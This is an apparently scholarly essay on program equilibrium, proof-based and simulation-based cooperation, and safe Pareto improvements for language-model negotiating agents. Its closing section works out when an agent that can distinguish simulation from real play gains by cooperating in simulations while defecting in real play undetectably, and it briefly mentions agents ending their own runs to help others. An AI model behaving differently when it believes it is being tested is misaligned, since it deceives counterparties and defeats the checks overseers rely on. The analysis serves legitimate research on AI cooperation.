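# Program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements when the players are language-model agents

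## What program games assume about their players

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In its standard models, each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and arrangements that would benefit everyone often fail because the players can't rely on each other. Program equilibrium applies when each player instead writes a computer program to act on its behalf, and each program receives the other's text before acting. An offer such as "I will cooperate if you will" then has an exact meaning, and it can hold even between selfish players who meet only once. Safe Pareto improvements, a newer family of results, concern players who delegate a conflict to representatives and want to make it less harmful.

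Language-model agents have made both ideas practically relevant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of AI agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. It lists difficulty in forming credible commitments, meaning promises that the other side has good reason to believe, among the factors that can cause failures between such agents. A software agent looks like the sort of player the theorems describe, but how well it matches depends on what the theorems assume.

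### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the standard test case, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The player gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. So both defect and get 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

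If a player cooperates with probability $p$ and its opponent independently cooperates with probability $q$, the player's average payoff is $2pq - p(1-q) + 3(1-p)q$, which simplifies to $3q - p$. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If $q$ does not depend on $p$, the player's best choice is $p = 0$. But if the player reduces $p$ and $q$ falls by more than a third of that reduction, the player's payoff falls. Cooperation between selfish players needs some mechanism that makes $q$ respond to $p$ at least that strongly.

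### Programs as players

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an example in which two programmers share a computer and each decides whether to open some private disk space to public use. The payoffs make this decision a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the base game. In the program game built on it, each player submits a program. The computer runs each program with access to the other's text, and each program outputs an action in the base game or a probability for each action. The players then receive the base-game payoffs.

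Let $U_1(a, b)$ be the first player's expected payoff when it submits program $a$ and its opponent submits $b$. The pair $(a, b)$ is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the program game, if $U_1(a', b) \le U_1(a, b)$ for every program $a'$ available to the first player and the matching condition holds for the second player. Unlike in the base game, a player who changes its program may also change its opponent's action. For example, if the opponent's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, submitting any other text lowers $q$ from 1 to 0, and the player who submits it gets at most 0 instead of the 2 it would have got with a copy.

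The idea of program equilibrium predates the term. R. P. McAfee had it in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard (1988) reached it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's argument that two fully rational players in the same position must decide alike and should therefore cooperate. He replaced the people with programs that receive each other's code, which avoided having to define "rational". Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

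Tennenholtz also showed that a program equilibrium exists for every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each gets at least its floor, the amount below which the others cannot push it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the floor is 0, so each player must cooperate at least a third as often as the other. Full cooperation meets this condition, but so does an outcome in which one player always cooperates, the other cooperates one time in three, and their payoffs are 0 and about 2.67. Mutual defection is also possible, since two programs that ignore their input and defect are in equilibrium with each other. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players will reach.

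*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the result from programs to commitment devices of any kind. "Folk theorem" is the traditional name for similar results about repeated games, but programs and devices achieve the same payoffs in a game played once. In one of the paper's examples, a divorce, each spouse may hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else, while a tough lawyer always fights. If the spouses' payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for each spouse to hire a flexible lawyer.

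The commitment folk theorem applies to any two-player game with finitely many actions. For each such game, there is a set of devices such that every payoff pair that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, and that gives each at least its floor, results from some equilibrium in the choice of devices. The commitments are voluntary, in that each player can still simply play the game, without reacting to the other's device or letting that device react to the player's own action.

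The "coordinating" part goes beyond Tennenholtz. In one example game, two fighters get 2 each, a lone fighter gets 10 while the other player gets 0, and both get 0 if neither fights. Players who randomise independently, each fighting with probability $f$, get $10f - 8f^2$ apiece, which never exceeds 3⅛. Taking turns as the lone fighter would average 5 each, but the game is played only once. Kalai and colleagues instead have each player submit a random number between 0 and 1 with its device. The fractional part of the sum decides who fights, and neither player can bias it alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this refinement adds nothing, because $3q - p$ contains no product of $p$ and $q$, so independent randomising already reaches every payoff pair that coordination could.

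The devices must also avoid circularity. If two shops each advertise "$50 below any competitor's price", they cannot both keep that promise. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a device respond only to the other device (here, the text of the advertisement), not to the action that device produces.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A second family of results, which starts from conflict, concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who each send a representative to play a game. Each player trusts its representative's skill and would by default tell it to play as best it can. They ask whether the players could all benefit by agreeing on other instructions, such as ruling out some actions or valuing outcomes differently from the players themselves, without estimating how the representatives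 are likely to play. An SPI is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off however the representatives would have played the original, given stated assumptions about how they play, and that strictly improves at least one possible outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to changes in the programs that players submit in program games. All of these results rely on credible commitment, because a player who suspects that the other side's representative has secret instructions to play as before has no reason to change its own instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a weaker kind of commitment, which the other side can verify only after the fact.

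### Three premises

Both families assume that each side can read the other's program, that each player is one well-defined procedure, and that preferences are fixed. People tend to read more into each assumption than the mathematics needs.

In Tennenholtz's proof, a program reads another by comparing two strings of characters, and it doesn't need to represent what the other program does or why. Kalai and colleagues need only a rule that assigns an action to each pair of devices. The idea that one agent studies another's code and works out its intentions is an interpretation of these results, though some later constructions do have programs prove facts about each other. The theorems do require that the text a program receives is the text that runs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls full access a strong assumption,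 because a deployed model may answer queries without exposing its weights, and agents may know little more than that they come from the same model family. It uses the term "partial transparency" for settings in which a program receives some information about its opponent's program but not the whole program. Kalai and colleagues had already asked what devices could achieve if the other side observed them imperfectly, and the earlier work they cite on hidden delegation reached mixed conclusions.

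A well-defined procedure always stops and returns a definite answer. Tennenholtz guarantees this by using a programming language without loops. The answer may be a probability, so a program that cooperates 70% of the time is well defined. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, note that of the two founding models, Tennenholtz's lets the program randomise as it runs, while Kalai and colleagues' keeps the device deterministic and lets its owner randomise over which device to submit. Neither model requires that a human wrote the program or could understand it. Duclaux and colleagues count model weights, company bylaws and governmental constitutions as possible programs.

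The gap between theorem and interpretation is widest for preferences. The payoffs in a program equilibrium belong to whoever submits the programs, and Critch and colleagues accordingly describe the program game as one between the agents' designers. For an AI agent, this means its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The program itself needs no utility function, and the equilibrium holds even if the program simply cooperates with exact copies of itself. Evidence that a language model lacks stable preferences therefore does not by itself undermine program equilibrium. It is a much stronger objection to safe Pareto improvements, where the principals may need a representative that reliably values outcomes as instructed.

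The principals' payoffs, however, have to stay fixed and, in most of this literature, everyone has to know them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* observes that earlier work had neglected private information. The principals also have to foresee what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues show that games between fully specified programs of a few lines can end in ways that surprise people who have read every line, so even perfect reading does not ensure that principals can predict the outcome. They argue that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot predict the outcome of a single game.

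### The parts of a deployed agent

Suppose a manufacturer has a language-model agent negotiate with its suppliers. The agent's core is its weights, the learned numbers that, with the network's architecture, determine the model's output probabilities. The weights put in doubt the premise that players can read each other's programs. A supplier with a copy could check whether two weight files match, which is all that string comparison requires, but could not tell from reading billions of numbers how the agent will bargain. Often the supplier has no copy, because the developer keeps the weights private.

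The same weights behave differently under different prompts. A prompt contains the manufacturer's instructions and any text that has arrived since, including the supplier's messages. A program game would treat the instructions as program and the later text as input, but the model processes both as one stream, so it is hard to say where the program ends. The manufacturer also has a strong reason to hide its instructions, which may state the highest price it will pay. If rewording the prompt changes which outcomes the model favours, that also casts doubt on the assumption that players have fixed preferences.

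The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies prompts, memory and tools and carries out the model's actions. It is the part closest to what Tennenholtz had in mind, because it is code in a programming language that another party could read line by line if the owner allowed it. But the scaffold also determines what counts as an action. If the model writes "we accept" and the scaffold forwards every acceptance to a human manager for approval, the offer is not accepted until the manager approves it, so the manager is part of the decision procedure. Kalai and colleagues call this partial commitment, where a device narrows its owner's options and the owner chooses among those that remain. They left the theory of it for later work.

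Sampling draws text from the model's probabilities. This randomness breaks no premise in itself, but it makes the reading premise harder to satisfy, because the supplier needs to know the probability $p$ and observes only a single action. One cooperative act is nearly as likely at $p = 0.9$ as at $p = 1$. An agent that lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.9 gains 0.1 if $q$ stays the same, and still comes out ahead as long as $q$ falls by less than a thirtieth in response.

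In 1988, Howard identified a problem with memory: if the stored data that a program uses counts as part of the program, as he assumed, then a player that keeps records of past games changes its own type. By that rule, an agent with notes from last week's talks is no longer the program that a supplier inspected last week. Howard's solution was to let programs keep records that they never consult when playing the game in question, but this would defeat the purpose of taking notes for a negotiating agent.

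Program games assume that it is settled who the players are, but this is unclear when a model runs as many copies. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, and Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. If the manufacturer runs fifty instances, the player could be one instance, all fifty, or the model that they share with half the suppliers' agents. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports on recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. This looks irrational if each run is a player with its own payoff, but ordinary if the group is the player.

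All these parts change as the developer replaces the weights, the manufacturer rewrites the prompt, and an engineer patches the scaffold. A program game has no such updates, because it ends once the players have submitted their programs and the programs have run. An update between inspection and action breaks the link between the program inspected and the program that acts, on which the reading premise depends. It also leaves unclear whether the old and new versions are one procedure and, if it involves retraining, may shift any preferences the model had. Freezing the agent would solve this, but Hammond and colleagues expect systems that adapt while deployed to have an advantage over those that do not.

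## Programs that compare source code or prove facts about it

Tennenholtz's proof relies on a program that later authors call CliqueBot. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two match exactly, and defects otherwise. CliqueBot needs access to its own text, and in the Python sketches by Critch and colleagues, each program carries a copy of its source.

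If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate. The pair is a program equilibrium because a player who submits any other text gets at most 0 instead of 2, as the previous section showed.

Suppose one player adds a blank space at the end of a line. Both comparisons fail, both programs defect, and each player's payoff drops from 2 to 0, although nobody tried to cheat. Renaming a variable has the same effect. Every spelling of CliqueBot is in equilibrium with itself but defects against every other spelling, so if two principals write CliqueBot independently, their programs will almost certainly both defect. To cooperate, the principals have to agree on the exact text first. Critch and colleagues recall that LaVictoire and colleagues, in 2014, judged exact matching too fragile for practical use and suggested that programs use formal logic to reason about each other instead.

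### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, introduced FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. The opponent's source code doesn't have to match FairBot's. The proof must be in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express facts about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. The original FairBot has unlimited time to look for a proof, so no real computer could run it.

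DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is the bounded version. It checks whether any string of up to $k$ characters is a valid proof that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. With $k = 10$, DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof of that fact fits in ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be ample for facts this simple.

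If the formal system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So no player can get the payoff of 3 against DupocBot, and the best they can get is the 2 from mutual cooperation. If two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, they are therefore in equilibrium.

It is much less obvious that both copies cooperate when $k$ is large enough, but they do. Each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other copy, an identical program, cooperates. Such a proof would seem to have to contain a proof that contains a further proof, and so on without end, in which case the search would fail and both copies would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what the copies would do, and about 95% wrongly expected defection.

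### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "the statement $P$ has a proof in the system". Löb showed that if the system can prove $\Box P \to P$, or "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", then it can also prove $P$. To prove $P$, it is therefore enough to prove this conditional.

The recipe is useful for DupocBot because finding a proof that it cooperates causes it to cooperate. It is of little use for ordinary mathematical statements, such as those about prime numbers, because finding a proof doesn't cause them to be true. Let $P$ be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If there is a proof of $P$ within the limit, the search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, so $P$ is true. The formal system can prove this implication from the code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove $P$ itself, and both copies find this proof.

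The derivation avoids the endless nesting by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let $\Psi$ be a sentence equivalent to "if $\Psi$ has a proof, then $P$". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Then the system can prove "if $\Psi$ has a proof, then $P$". It can also prove that $\Psi$ has a proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting these together gives a proof of $P$.
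2. A proof of $P$ makes $P$ true. So if $\Psi$ has a proof, then $P$.
3. The last sentence of step 2 is $\Psi$, so the argument up to this point has proved $\Psi$.
4. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, step 2 gives $P$.

For DupocBot the proof also has to fit within $k$ characters. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, showed that it does once $k$ is large enough. The proof has to mention $k$, but writing $k$ takes only about as many symbols as it has digits, and the rest of the proof also grows much more slowly than $k$. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. It also assumes that the proof system can confirm a proof of length $\ell$ with a second proof whose length is proportional to $\ell$. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for one specific system. Their bound on the second proof's length is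 much looser, a polynomial of degree 16, but it suffices because the argument applies it only to proofs that are far shorter than $k$.

Critch and colleagues offer a comparison with human institutions. Suppose two companies each have a firm policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and they have inspected each other thoroughly enough to confirm these policies. If they then sign a statement that both will cooperate, the statement is self-fulfilling. This is because of the policies and the inspections; the statement is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

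The same mechanism works equally well for defection. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and it never exploits anyone. But for large $k$, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, because a proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make itself true.

### What proof adds to exact matching

DupocBot cooperates with programs whose code is very different from its own, provided that their cooperation is easy enough to verify. One example is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, which is a weaker condition than DupocBot's. But even if an opponent with complicated code would cooperate, DupocBot defects if the shortest proof of this is longer than $k$. Critch and colleagues present this as an advantage because it rewards programs for being legible, but it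 also penalizes any agent that can't be legible.

Randomness does less damage to cooperation. Critch and colleagues also describe a DupocBot that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$ and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability $q$. With $q = 0.9$, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random draws are independent. Each player's average payoff is then 1.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If one player lowers its probability even slightly below 0.9, the other can no longer find the required proof and always defects, although a single observed action would hardly reveal the change.

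Searching for a proof by going through strings in alphabetical order is slow in practice, because it takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order. If the search begins with the known proof of self-cooperation, two copies finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only with opponents the programmer anticipated. For others, the program would need heuristics like those used by automated theorem provers. Critch and colleagues conjecture that such a DupocBot could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer, but leave building one as an open problem.

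### What the machine-checked version settled

Self-referential arguments are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks their work, but they do have to trust an existing library of formal logic and ten definitions that specify what the theorems are about.

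The work exposed a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and had stated in an exercise that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In fact, for large $k$ it defects against every opponent, because it can prove the conditional whatever the opponent does. If there is a proof of the conditional, the program defects. That makes "I cooperate" false, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the conditional would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the conditional can be proved.

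Duclaux and colleagues also proved, for a suitably chosen formal system, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates at every value of $k$, for payoffs of 3 and −1 respectively. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome and had most of an argument for it. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so they ought to take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because then CupodBot would be exploiting it. But swapping the words in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, where a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than its mirror image. In the system Duclaux and colleagues chose, the two action symbols stand for 0 and 1, the axioms don't specify which is which, and every symbol adds one to the length of a proof. Swapping the symbols therefore turns any proof into an equally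 long proof of the mirrored statement, which completes the argument. A different proof system would need a separate argument.

Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the formalisation decides 69 of them. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. For example, one program cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none, so it cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within the limit $k$, that the other program's search, also limited to $k$, found nothing. If no such proof fits within $k$, DupocBot defects while the other program cooperates; otherwise both cooperate.

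Nobody knows which it is. A short enough proof would yield, for large $n$, a proof about $n$ symbols long that the system contains no contradiction of length $n$ or less. Whether proofs that short exist is an open problem in logic. The question arises even for a natural policy such as "Cooperate unless I find something wrong with you." That policy is reasonable for a cautious agent, but an opponent that demands proof may be unable to verify that the agent will cooperate.

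Tennenholtz's theorem leaves open which equilibrium a population would reach, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied this with eight of these programs and the payoffs used here. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as does a mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times in 18. But in simulations where programs that earned more than average became more common, every population ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the unresolved pairings, 95.9% did. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this set. These results come from a small, hand-picked set of programs, each of which has access to its opponent's entire text.

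### Replacing source code with weights

CliqueBot could compare two weight files directly, but requiring an exact match is too strict for neural networks. Training slightly shifts most of the weights between checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save at intervals. Two neighbouring checkpoints may therefore answer nearly every question alike, but CliqueBot's rule would stop them from cooperating because their files differ.

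Prompts add to the problem because they differ for good reasons, such as each side's secret price limit. Ignoring them would make the comparison worthless, since a principal could keep the shared weights and add an instruction to defect. To allow for different checkpoints, a scaffold could accept any weight file on an approved list. But someone would first have to establish that each version on the list behaves acceptably, which requires the judgement about behaviour that string comparison was supposed to avoid.

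Two networks can even behave identically on every input and have different weights. Consider a small network that computes

$$y = a_1\, r(w_1 x) + a_2\, r(w_2 x),$$

where $r$ is a fixed function and each term is the contribution of one hidden unit. Exchanging $(a_1, w_1)$ with $(a_2, w_2)$ changes the file but leaves $y$ as it was for every $x$. A layer of 1,000 hidden units has more than $10^{2567}$ orderings, all of which compute the same function. This particular ambiguity is easy to remove, for instance by sorting the units by weight before comparing. But Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that networks trained from different random starting points can also behave similarly with drastically different weights, and no reordering will make those files match.

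An alternative is to compare what the networks do, but Rice's theorem seems to stand in the way. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, suppose a procedure could recognise cooperation in every program. For any computation, we can write a program that runs the computation and then cooperates. This program cooperates exactly if the computation stops, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any given computation stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

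Lin and colleagues list this among the practical hurdles for program equilibrium, but it is less of a hurdle than it sounds. DupocBot doesn't need a verdict on every program. When it can't find a proof it gives up and defects, so what it loses is cooperation with some willing opponents, and it is never exploited as a result. A fixed network with a limited context escapes Rice's theorem altogether. It performs a set amount of arithmetic for each token, the unit of text that it reads and writes, and only finitely many prompts fit in its context. In principle one could try them all. (A scaffold that runs the model in a loop with unlimited memory is a general program again, and the theorem applies to it unless the owner caps the loop.)

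The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test one by one. Formal verification methods for neural networks analyze whole sets of inputs at once. A typical result is a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters the label a network assigns to it. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units allow up to $2^{300}$ patterns, more than $10^{90}$. Verification tools therefore use bounds that cover many patterns together. Loose bounds take less computation but leave more questions unanswered.

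Verification also needs a mathematical statement of the property to be proved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperates" is a single output. In a negotiation over deliveries, it is hard to say which messages would count as cooperating, and existing proofs about small changes to an image don't help define this. Source code is easier to verify, though much is untried there too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, favour programs over weights partly because people can inspect programs and sometimes verify them formally. They did no formal verification in their experiments, and they leave open whether code written by language models can satisfy machine-checked safety proofs.

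In a game played once, most of this work seems avoidable. DupocBot only has to determine what its opponent does on one input, DupocBot's own text. If the opponent is a deterministic network, DupocBot can do this by running it once on that input, and Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful run is itself a kind of proof. But if DupocBot is also a network, its text includes its weights, and the opponent must be able to take them as input.

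Lin and colleagues call the difficulty of having neural networks read each other's weights the representational bottleneck. They argue first that a network that takes another network's weights as input needs an input layer large enough to hold them. This makes it larger, so the other network must grow in order to read it, and so on. Even without this regress, at one token per weight, a network of 10 billion weights would fill a million-token context 10,000 times over. Second, they argue that the reading network would have to learn to recognise when different weight files produce the same behaviour. They say there is currently no viable solution to this.

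The argument is strong against networks that read each other directly, but it does not cover all of program equilibrium. CliqueBot compares files of any size with a few lines of ordinary code. DupocBot can read texts much longer than itself, so the regress comes from the networks' fixed input layer and does not apply to all programs that read each other. Lin and colleagues also argue from how networks are built. They did not test this by training networks to read weights, but went straight to their preferred remedy of having language models write strategies as code. They consider the open exchange of strategies justified where agents have no reason to deceive each other, as in fully cooperative tasks, or in self-play, where a single system trains against itself. Neither case applies to the supplier and the manufacturer.

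### Whether transparent agents learn to cooperate

Even if the bottleneck disappeared, agents would still have to acquire a policy like DupocBot's, which machine learning doesn't necessarily produce. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) describes one of the few experiments on the question. Its results were mixed, but in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the main result was that transparent reinforcement-learning agents converged to cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that such agents do not converge to cooperation.

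Each of Hutter's agents consists of four probabilities: how often it predicts its opponent's action before acting, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without predicting. To stop the agents from predicting each other forever, each must act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 30, and mutual defection gives each 10. After every round, each agent adjusts its probabilities in the direction that would raise its own payoff.

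Agents that treat the opponent as fixed while making this adjustment learn to always defect, even if Hutter starts them close to a policy of returning cooperation for cooperation. They mostly cooperate for a few hundred steps, and then cooperation decays. Against an opponent that reciprocates but occasionally defects by mistake, cooperating unconditionally earns a slightly higher payoff than reciprocating because it avoids rounds of retaliation. The agents therefore drift towards unconditional cooperation, and once an opponent cooperates regardless, agents no longer have a reason to reward its cooperation.

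The outcome changes when each agent also considers how its own adjustment will affect the opponent's next one. In 100 runs of 1,000 steps, the better-off agent averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74, close to the 30 that full cooperation would give. When the agents assumed that their opponent's steps were about three times their actual size, mutual cooperation was almost certain.

Anticipating the opponent's learning helped much less in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent could use this foresight to force its opponent to swerve. When both agents used a simplified version of the learning rule with large assumed steps, each expected the other to swerve, and they crashed. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's summary is therefore right about the simple learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma but wrong about learners that anticipate each other's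 learning.

These results aren't evidence about whether one network can read another, because Hutter's agents have four probabilities rather than billions of weights and are given an exact formula for how each responds to the other. They do show that even when agents are transparent and a suitable policy is available, a principal who wants an agent to behave like DupocBot can't count on ordinary training to find that behaviour or preserve it.

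### The same model on both sides

The manufacturer and the supplier do not need to interpret a model's billions of weights if both download the same open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it with the same prompt, scaffold and sampling settings. Each can compute a short fingerprint of every file and compare it with the other's. This is very nearly CliqueBot's situation. The prompt would have to cover both roles, buyer and seller, and private facts such as price limits would have to stay out of the compared text and reach the agents as separate data.

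CliqueBot cooperates with its copies only because its text contains a rule to do so. Two copies of a language model share the model's tendencies, which may include defecting, so the shared prompt or scaffold must contain the rule. A scaffold can apply the rule exactly, while a model that reads it in a prompt follows it only with some probability $p$. If both copies cooperate independently with probability $p$, each player averages $2p$. Models that cooperate half the time therefore average 1 each, instead of the 2 they would get if both always cooperated.

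Unlike with a closed model, each party can run its own copy as often as it likes to estimate $p$ beforehand, at least for situations similar to the ones it tries. This is much easier than proving a theorem about the weights, but it guarantees nothing about untested inputs.

The arrangement is as brittle as CliqueBot. If the supplier fixes a bug in its scaffold, the fingerprints no longer match, and both sides defect until the manufacturer installs the same fix. This problem is manageable because companies can coordinate their updates. A more serious weakness is that matching fingerprints show only that both sides disclosed the same files. The supplier could run different files from the ones it disclosed, and comparing the disclosed files would not reveal this.

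## Programs that simulate their opponent

DupocBot has to prove something about its opponent, which is usually infeasible when the opponent is a large neural network. Running the network is much easier. A program that simulates its opponent needs a working copy and the right input, but it doesn't need to know how the weights produce an answer. Two networks that always act alike are therefore interchangeable to it, even if their weights differ. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) count simulation's ability to work on programs that nobody can interpret as a practical advantage over proof.

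If both players submit a program that simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies the result, neither program ever gives an answer. The first copy runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end.

### The grounded FairBot

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simple fix, a program called the grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against the grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

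When two copies meet, each run either stops, with probability $\epsilon$, or starts one more run. Counting the first, the chain has $1/\epsilon$ runs on average. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the average is 20, and the probability of more than 100 runs is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both players cooperate however long the chain is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the players play the game only once, and the repetition happens inside the computation.

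In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Filan objected that most of this computation is wasted, because the copies keep simulating each other until a random draw stops them. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain directly. That is plausible for a few lines of code. If a language model makes the choice at each step, there is no obvious shortcut, and each player has to run a model about 20 times to make one decision.

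### Why cooperation pays

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability $p$ whenever it runs against the grounded FairBot. The grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability $q = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)p$, and the opponent's payoff is

$$3q - p = 3\epsilon + p(2 - 3\epsilon).$$

If $\epsilon$ is below 2/3, this rises with $p$, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, always defecting would earn it 0.15. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit of 2/3 and allows the players to choose different values of $\epsilon$. One player can choose zero, since the other's draws are enough to end the chain.

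The randomness of a language model's output does not by itself break the mechanism, because the grounded FairBot copies one simulated act without estimating $p$. If the opponent cooperates in 90% of simulations, the grounded FairBot copies cooperation in 90% of them. An opponent that lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.9 therefore earns 1.815 instead of 2.

Mistakes by the grounded FairBot itself do more harm. Suppose a model is given the rule in a prompt and defects by accident in 1% of runs. Every run outside that one in the chain of simulations copies the mistake, so at $\epsilon = 0.05$ two such agents each cooperate only 83% of the time. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the average chain has two runs and they cooperate 98% of the time, but an opponent that always defects then earns 1.5 by exploiting the grounded FairBot. It is better to put the rule in the scaffold, where ordinary code can make the random draw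 and copy the result exactly.

Unlike CliqueBot, the grounded FairBot cooperates with programs quite different from itself. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that it cooperates with DupocBot, ignoring the limit on proof length. The grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so it cooperates if DupocBot does. A proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, which would in turn make the grounded FairBot cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

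The grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Filan regrets this because people do submit naive programs to real tournaments. Oesterheld answers that an apparently naive program may be part of a larger strategy. A player could choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that first simulates how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator, and cooperates only if the opponent did. An agent that meets the unconditional cooperator can't be sure that it isn't in such a simulation, where defecting would cause the other program to defect against it.

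### When an agent can tell simulation from real play

In a program game, a simulated program receives the same kind of input as a real one, so it cannot tell whether it is being simulated. Cooper and colleagues compare it to a player in a repeated game who never knows which round is the last. A language-model agent may have clues that it is being simulated, such as a suspiciously tidy scenario or a tool that returns made-up data.

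Suppose an agent cooperates in simulation with probability $a$ and defects in real play with probability $b$, and $\epsilon$ is close to zero. The grounded FairBot cooperates with probability $a$, while the agent really cooperates with probability $1-b$. The agent's payoff is $3a - (1-b)$, which exceeds the 2 from honest cooperation if

$$3a + b > 3.$$

An agent that can always tell simulation from real play can set $a = b = 1$ and earn 3. This deviation is undetectable, because the agent still cooperates in every simulation. An agent that can't tell them apart has $a = 1 - b$, so the left side is $3 - 2b$ and it never benefits from deviating. In general, an agent gains by deviating only if it defects in real play more than three times as often as it mistakenly defects in simulation. If it guesses correctly with the same probability in both settings, it must be right more than 75% of the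 time.

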